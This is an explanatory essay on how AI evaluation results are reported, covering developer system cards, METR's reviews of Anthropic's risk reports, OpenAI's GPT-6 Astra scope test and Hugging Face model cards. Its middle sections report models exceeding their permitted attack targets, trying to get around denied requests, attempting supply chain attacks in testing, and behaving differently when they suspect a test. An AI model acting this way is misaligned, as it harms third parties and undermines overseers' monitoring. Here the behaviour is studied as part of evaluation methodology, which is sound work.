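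The comparison has limits. The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and the researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so other developers' reports were probably worse. The checklist also leaves out red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task, which can be more persuasive than a set of questions. Because STREAM measures only reporting, a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test well.

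### The Audit Cards survey

A few months earlier, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) had examined a wider range of documents for *Audit Cards*. They chose 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, and scored each on nine items. A report got 2 points for comprehensive information on an item, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Item | Average score (out of 2) |
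|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including how testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on integrity and 13 scored zero on access. None got full marks on either. Access includes whether testers could turn off a model's safeguards and how much time they had, which largely determine whether a model's low test score is informative.

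The integrity score matters most for outside testers, because readers can usually guess who paid for a developer's own tests. But all seven reports by outside organisations, including three by METR, scored zero on it. The outside reports averaged just under 1.0 overall, compared with 0.8 for the developers' 13 reports. Outside testing at the time therefore provided a second opinion, but its reports were only slightly fuller than the developers' own.

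Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report covered each item. A tester who said that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. The scale is also coarse, and 20 reports are too few to rank organisations. Google DeepMind's four documents had averages from 0.56 to 1.44.

### Right conclusions, weak evidence

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in a June 2025 article, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were not too dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

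OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for high risk. Google gave multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not state what score would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies did too little to draw out their models' full abilities and gave outsiders too little information to judge how much this lowered the scores.

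The STREAM comparison later supported much of this, particularly on missing human scores and on the results that would have overturned a conclusion. Details of a weapons test might help an attacker, so a developer could have more evidence than it can safely publish. That gives it some reason to withhold the questions, but much less reason to withhold a threshold or the number of attempts. A developer can also ask an outside expert to vouch for the details it withholds, and STREAM gives credit for doing so.

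A developer could also reply that its conclusion was right. This is often true, but it doesn't show that the report supported the conclusion. When METR reviews Anthropic's claims, it asks separately whether Anthropic has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim overall.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the survey, because it had too few respondents, unsuitable answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument about the risk, Anthropic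 overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic from the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. This is a serious criticism even though the conclusion survived, because nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and had already written a second review to cover the planned changes.

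### METR's sections in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also includes outside testers' summaries in its system cards. METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) also published on its website on November 9, opens with a note on independence. As with Opus 5.5, METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. A note like this provides information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from METR's earlier reports.

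Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic for early access to its models. Readers cannot tell how Anthropic used its right to edit, because they cannot compare the draft with the final version. Anthropic may only have corrected facts and removed secrets. METR's approval makes it unlikely that the summary contains anything METR considers false, but it is weaker evidence that nothing important is missing.

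The summary was also out of date when it appeared. It contains METR's observations from September 23, which was 47 days before the release. METR later called the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. More training usually makes a model more capable, so a test of an early snapshot is more likely to underestimate the released model than to overestimate it. METR directs readers to a fuller assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published four days before the card, for which it had much more internal information.

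METR described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a strong result in a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information Anthropic provided through a questionnaire and an interview. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied even more on Anthropic. Its primary evidence included the company's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and it described its own few tests as a complement. This kind of outside review can expose bad reasoning, but it can't catch an error in the 212 scores unless METR reruns the benchmarks.

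In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers. It also concluded that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and added that external testing was "consistent with this determination". METR had asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. But it had not set out to verify any threshold, so its findings could be consistent with a pace just below double or well below it.

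According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in its fuller assessment that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic can truthfully write that its measures do not show a doubling, but this is weak evidence that no doubling has happened, since METR's range extends well above 2. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, and the objection is reasonable given these figures.

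### Reviews of the August Risk Report

The August Risk Report also covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods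 would detect a higher risk. A low rating that depends on limited ability will become harder to defend as models become more capable.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving them out made the safeguards look better, though a company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could show an attacker how to avoid detection. The missing parts of a redacted report therefore don't necessarily support its conclusion.

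Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto right still limits what readers can learn from published reviews in general, because they would never see any that a developer had blocked.

A second review followed on November 5 under different terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. The terms of METR's recent work for Anthropic compare as follows:

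| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's information and a few tests over ten business days | Review and edit |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redact |
| AI research review, November | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |
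| Summary for Mythos 5.2, November | Access to an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit |

METR had extensive internal data for its November review. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research.

### GPT-6 Astra's test of staying within scope

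Some safety tests measure what a model does rather than what it can do. OpenAI built one after an incident involving Hugging Face and introduced it with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time and Astra never did.

The result appears in the introduction to the launch announcement. To find it in the table, readers have to match the numbers with a row called "ExploitGym honeypot", which lists 48.2% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. A honeypot is a decoy that tempts an intruder, so the test probably placed an attractive target outside the permitted area. The announcement leaves several questions open:

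| What readers need to know | What the announcement provides |
|---|---|
| How many times each model took the test | Nothing |
| What counted as a violation | A one-sentence description |
| Whether safeguards were on | They were off for Sol; the wording is unclear for Astra |
| Which effort setting OpenAI used | A general note that scores are "the maximum at any effort" |
| How competing models did | Blank columns |

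The number of runs matters because a model that occasionally commits violations can easily commit none in a short test. If n independent runs produce no violations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n. This limit is 14% for 20 runs, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000.

If Sol's score of 48.2% is a simple share of runs, OpenAI must have run Sol at least 56 times, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 48.2 (27 out of 56 does). If Astra also had 56 runs, the upper limit on its violation rate would be about 5%. Chance therefore can't explain the difference between the two models, but Astra's true rate could still be far from zero. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 violations in a million similar tasks. OpenAI could have settled this by reporting the number of runs, as it did in the Astra system card for another alignment test,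 a simulation that used more than 54,000 examples of its staff's work with Codex.

The same approach gives a different answer for another test in the table, which measures whether models try to get around a denied request. Sol scored 0.29% and Astra 0.00%. Sol's score could be a single violation in about 345 runs, in which case the difference between the models would mean almost nothing.

The note on effort settings is ambiguous for tests like these, because the maximum is the best result for a capability score but the worst for a violation rate. Read literally, the note would mean that Astra had no violations at any setting OpenAI tried. If OpenAI meant the most favourable result, Astra may have broken the rules at other settings.

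Without scores for competing models, readers also cannot tell whether Astra performs unusually well or Sol performed unusually badly. OpenAI's benchmark of safe computer use suggests that the gap is partly due to Sol's poor performance. Of the five models tested, Astra had the lowest rate of bad outcomes, at 2.4%, and Sol had the highest, at 22.0%. Claude Fable 5.1, the closest competitor, had a rate of 9.5%. If OpenAI had compared Astra only with Sol, Astra's lead would have looked nearly three times as large.

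A model could also avoid violations by giving up early or refusing the task. This is unlikely for Astra, which solved 42.4% of the tasks in the ordinary ExploitGym benchmark without production safeguards, but its success rate on solvable tasks in the new test would be better evidence. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 shows why safety results should be reported alongside results on helpfulness. The model had a record-low refusal rate for malicious requests and the highest rate of help on legitimate and dual-use security tasks.

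Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of behaviour, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

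Test awareness could considerably lower the measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all transcripts but never in the 43% where it acts on its awareness of the test. Its rate in the remaining 57% is then 2%/0.57, or about 3.5%. If the two groups of scenarios are otherwise alike, the higher figure better estimates how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. OpenAI's announcement gives no comparable figure for the scope test, where an impossible task next to a tempting target might well make the model suspect a test.

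Outside testing has shown that Astra's 0% does not apply everywhere. Gooding's article for the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports independent tests that found gaps in monitoring and cases where Astra went beyond the scope of its task. In a supply chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other programs depend on, so the attack can harm people far outside the original task. OpenAI's test remains good evidence that Astra improved greatly on Sol in one kind of situation. To conclude that the improvement extends to other situations, readers would need results from testers who designed their own tasks and ran both models under the same conditions.

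## Evaluation results in model cards on Hugging Face

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards for a few dozen models. Far more models have only a short card on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and nobody has to approve its card. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2.94 million public models on the site. Some of these models come from large companies, but many come from individuals who adapted someone else's model.

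### Free text with data above it

Each model card on Hugging Face is a file named README.md in the model's repository, a folder that keeps a history of changes. In its guide to model cards, Hugging Face asks authors to cover intended uses, limitations, training, and evaluation results, and refers them to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. The main part of the file is free text, so authors can give results in a sentence, a table, or a picture, or leave them out.

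A block of structured data, made up of named fields and their values, appears above the text. It can record the model's licence, languages, training datasets and parent model. The website uses these fields for labels and search filters, so a visitor can, for example, list all the models derived from a particular parent.

The older way to put a score in this block is a set of fields called "model-index". Hugging Face based it on a format from Papers with Code, a website that ranked research results. The guide's example records a score for Yi-34B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company 01.AI:

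| Field | Entry for Yi-34B | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | text-generation | The kind of work the model does |
| Dataset | ai2_arc | The test questions |
| Metric | AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot) | The measure of performance |
| Value | 64.59 | The score |
| Source | Open LLM Leaderboard, with a link | Where the score came from |

The source field is the most useful of these because it shows that the number came from a public leaderboard, not from 01.AI. The metric field is less clear. It repeats the benchmark's name and gives the number of worked examples in the prompt (25), but readers have to guess that 64.59 is a percentage of correct answers.

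### Results files and community scores

Hugging Face announced a new system on February 4, 2026, and its *Changelog* (2026) has an entry for it the next day. In *Community Evals* (2026), the company complained that model cards, papers and evaluation platforms gave different scores for the same models. Its solution was to store scores in small files of their own and let anyone submit them. A score now reaches a model's page in four steps:

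1. The owner of a benchmark adds a file named eval.yaml to the benchmark's dataset, describing how to run the test. Hugging Face also has to put the benchmark on an approved list.
2. Someone with a score for a model writes it in a file for the model's .eval_results folder.
3. The model's author can add the file directly. Anyone else opens a pull request, a proposed change that other users can see and discuss.
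4. The website shows the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. An outsider's score appears with the label "community", without waiting for the author's approval.

Hugging Face planned to start with four benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were available at launch. InfoQ (2026) found that early reactions were few but mostly favourable.

According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a file needs only the dataset, the task and the score:

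```
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

The file may also include a date, a source and a note on settings, such as whether the model had tools. It has no separate fields for temperature or output length, the two settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for in every record. The benchmark's own file can specify some settings for everyone. The one for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, gives the instructions to the model and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. However, a person who submits a score may have run the test differently.

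Hugging Face's examples use two scales. The GPQA score is 0.412, presumably 41.2%, while a score on Humanity's Last Exam is 20.90. Unless the website converts such entries, mixing scales on one leaderboard could make a weaker model look far better than a stronger one. The Humanity's Last Exam example also has a source link named after a different benchmark, MMLU-Pro. It is only a template, but readers of real entries should check that the linked page supports the score.

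Model authors have considerable control over their pages. According to Hugging Face, an author can remove a disputed community score by closing the pull request. Authors need some protection against false scores, but this also lets them remove accurate low ones. The closed request stays in the repository's history, where few visitors will look. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard, which hides its results for that benchmark from the public on the model's page too.

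The "community" label applies only to open pull requests, so it disappears if the author accepts an outsider's score. The score then looks like the author's own unless the source field names the tester. This matters because scores from a second party are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their database.

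### What "verified" means

A score gets the "verified" label if its file contains a valid code called a verifyToken. The code shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's computing service, with Inspect AI, an open-source program for testing models. It is good evidence that the score came from a real run.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* and a help page from EvalEval, the group behind Evaluation Cards, both say the label means a result has been "independently verified". That is stronger than the published condition, which does not require the tester to be independent. An author could apparently get the label by running the test on Hugging Face's computers. The company's announcement also overstates the label by calling it proof that others can reproduce a result, since one run does not show what a second would produce. The label can't rule out that the model saw the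 questions in training, which Hugging Face acknowledges its system will not prevent.

Under the older format, "verified" had a different meaning: Hugging Face's own evaluator had produced the score. In lewtun's *Add verifyToken field to evaluation results*, a pull request on a model's page, a bot from Hugging Face's automatic model evaluator asked the author to accept a code showing this so that the results would stay verified. Visitors to an older page therefore need to know which system a "verified" score came from.

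### How many cards include results

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022. They found cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, although their main text gives the share as 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The team used keywords to find the sections of each card. Only 15.4% of cards, or about 4,900, had an evaluation section, while 74.3% had a training section. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section. The team found performance figures in 26.9% of evaluation sections, which would be about 1,300 cards, or 4% of the total. Its method classified sentences by topic, so it may have missed scores in tables. The results it found tended to be averages over a whole test set, not the breakdowns by group that Mitchell and colleagues had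 wanted.

Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found them for 67% of 1.86 million models. Half of the cards had about 238 words or fewer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models in January 2026 had no card.

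Several newer studies measured something similar to the 2022 count of evaluation sections, though none repeated it. Dong, Zhong and Miller (2025), in *ModelTables*, looked for tables in the cards of more than 1.1 million models. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, checked 500 popular sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards for various types of model.

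| Cards examined | Date of the data | What the researchers looked for | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32,111 cards | October 2022 | An evaluation section | 15.4% |
| The 100 most-downloaded models with cards | October 2022 | An evaluation section | 47% |
| 500 popular sentiment models | August 2024 | A reported score | About 40% |
| All non-empty cards among 1.1 million models | January 2025 | A table on any subject | About 17% |
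| 100 cards for various models | 2025 | Evaluation metrics | Over 90% |

The shares vary mainly because the samples differ. Popular models have better cards, and the 100 cards in the last row probably included many well-known models. Dong and colleagues' count of tables also includes lists of training settings, so fewer than 17% of cards had a table of results. A typical card on the site therefore probably still has no evaluation scores, although cards for well-known models typically do.

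Popularity is a weaker guide to a card's content among the most popular models. Chae and colleagues searched their 500 cards for safety-related words and found almost no connection between the number of these words and the number of downloads. The developer mattered more, with many safety terms in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Many safety sections also contained only general warnings, such as that a model might produce harmful content, and did not describe how anyone had tested for it.

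An automatic tool may find even less evaluation information than a human reader. Erfan and colleagues used one to convert the pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard records. On average, the tool filled in 19.5% of the fields on model-card documentation, and it left the metrics field empty in every record. Other researchers found many metrics on the site, so the tool probably failed to read them. A buyer who relies on such a tool would miss those scores.

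### The trial of fuller cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the cards averaged about 600 words.

The researchers added 26 of the cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

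effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for the other models)

For the first batch, this was 2.2% − 2.4%, or about −0.2 percentage points, which is effectively zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch is unconvincing. Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after both batches, and a general drop in activity would also have affected the comparison group. With only 16 models in the successful batch, the trial is weak evidence that better cards increase downloads. It can't isolate the effect of evaluation results, because the new cards added many kinds of information at once.

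### Retesting 500 sentiment models

Kadasi and colleagues also checked whether the scores on cards held up. The scores they used were F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision (P) is the share of texts the model labels positive, for example, that really are positive, and recall (R) is the share of positive texts it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Kadasi and colleagues tested sentiment analysis models from Hugging Face, averaging F1 over the three sentiments. Few model cards described the test data, so the researchers used public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news instead. About 88% of the models with a reported score scored lower on these datasets than on their cards, and the researchers concluded that the cards' authors had overstated performance.

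The evidence does not support so strong an accusation. A model trained and tested on film reviews can do worse on financial news even if the score on its card is accurate. One of the study's examples of poor performance is german-sentiment-bert, an individual contributor's model that ranked 12th for downloads but 266th for its score on the easier tweets. The model is for German, and the tweets were in English. Kadasi and colleagues themselves praise its author for documenting its performance clearly.

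The team also tested the models on 1,000 Reddit comments, where the average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because the four people who labelled the comments agreed only moderately on the labels. The study is stronger evidence that a score is of little use without a description of the test data. A user who knows that a model's author tested it on product reviews can expect worse results on political arguments.

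The completeness of a model's card was also a poor guide to the model's quality. Its correlation with the model's score was at most 0.23, while its correlation with download rank was 0.62. Authors may write more about models that are already popular, or users may prefer models with fuller cards.

### Scores that belong to another model

Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned (trained further on new data) or compressed versions of other models, and their cards often include the parent model's scores. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that a derived model's card often extends the parent's card, as with Llama-2-7B-Chat-GGML, a compressed version of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat-hf.

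Meta's own card for that model includes scores from the base model, the version before Meta trained it for conversation. One of these is 45.3% on MMLU. The card's only scores for the chat model itself are on tests of truthfulness and toxic language. The contributor who compressed the chat model described the new files and copied Meta's card below that description, so the 45.3% on the compressed model's page is still the base model's score.

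Copying the parent model's card is reasonable, since users also need its licence terms and warnings, but the scores should be labelled as the parent's. Verma found a small loss in one compressed model and none in another, so a parent's score is only a rough estimate for its compressed versions. Fine-tuning can change a model much more. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models' cards, recommends that a compressed model's card name the parent, the compression method and the loss of quality.

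Hugging Face already has some of the information needed to detect inherited scores. Authors can name a model's parent in the base_model field, and the website determines whether the new model is a fine-tune, a compressed copy, a merger of several models or an adapter (a small add-on to the parent). A program could compare the scores on both pages and flag identical ones. Benchmark leaderboards show only base models by default, which keeps most inherited scores out of the rankings but leaves them on the models' own pages.

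Researchers can also confuse related models. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (*EvalCards*, 2025) used published results to fill in a standard form for several models. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct they found nine capability scores, each with its metric and type of prompt. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base they found 11, six of them without a metric. Those 11 scores probably belong to Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions. They include 81.2% on IFEval, a test of that skill, which would be remarkably high for a base model.

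Other cards have a heading for results but nothing useful under it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". Hugging Face's training software can write a draft card and put "More information needed" under the headings it can't fill, and some authors publish the draft unchanged. Dong and colleagues excluded one paper from their data because the site's template links to it and many people forget to delete the link.

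The card for a sentiment model from the personal account philschmid is an example of uneven documentation. Kadasi and colleagues found that it listed all the training settings but did not describe the training procedure. The dataset was named elsewhere on the card but not in the training data section, so a program that checked only that section would have missed it.

Large developers also leave gaps. Alibaba's card for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model released in March 2025, shows its benchmark results in an image of a bar chart, and its evaluation section refers readers to a blog post. A keyword search like the one in the 2022 study would count that section as present. Sighted readers can use the chart, but software that collects tables cannot, and neither can blind readers unless someone has added a description. Alibaba could easily have put the scores in a text table.

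### What to expect from volunteers

Structured scores are easier to search, compare and correct than those in free text, and a source field lets readers trace a number to whoever produced it. The main objection is that many contributors are volunteers who lack the time or computing power to run tests. Dhar and colleagues partly share this concern and say that a reporting format should not require tests that need excessive computing power.

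Recording an existing score takes very little work, since the new format requires only three entries. skills.sh's *hugging-face-evaluation* describes a tool that can extract result tables from a card's text and convert them into structured data in the older format. If nobody checks the output, such a tool might copy a parent model's scores into a derived model's data, where they would look more official.

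Running a new test can be cheap or very expensive. Suppose a contributor has one graphics card that produces 1,000 tokens a second when it works on many questions at once:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Assumed tokens per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2,000 | About 7 minutes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2,000 | About 1.4 hours |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 731 | 1 million | About 8.5 days |

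The objection is therefore strong for tests of agents but weak for short question-and-answer tests. GPQA Diamond takes seven minutes, but with only 198 questions it could show that compression had badly damaged a model and would probably miss a loss of 1 or 2 points. Running the parent model on the same questions would make the comparison more precise and only double the time.

Writing the missing model cards would also take a lot of time, though most of the models without one hardly matter. Roughly 613,000 models in the data of Laufer and colleagues had no card, and at 40 minutes each, writing them would take more than 400,000 hours. But only about 3% of the 2.94 million models in the later snapshot had more than 100 downloads. Volunteers and Hugging Face could concentrate on those and ignore abandoned experiments.

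*Learning From the Best* suggests that platforms add simple checks for missing sections. These reminders would help authors who forgot to delete a placeholder or name the parent model. Requiring a score on every card would be a mistake, because the easiest way for volunteers to comply would be to copy the parent model's score. Hugging Face could instead offer a "not tested" option, which is quick to fill in and more useful than a score for the wrong model. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba would have much less excuse for choosing it, since they have the staff and computers to test every version they release.
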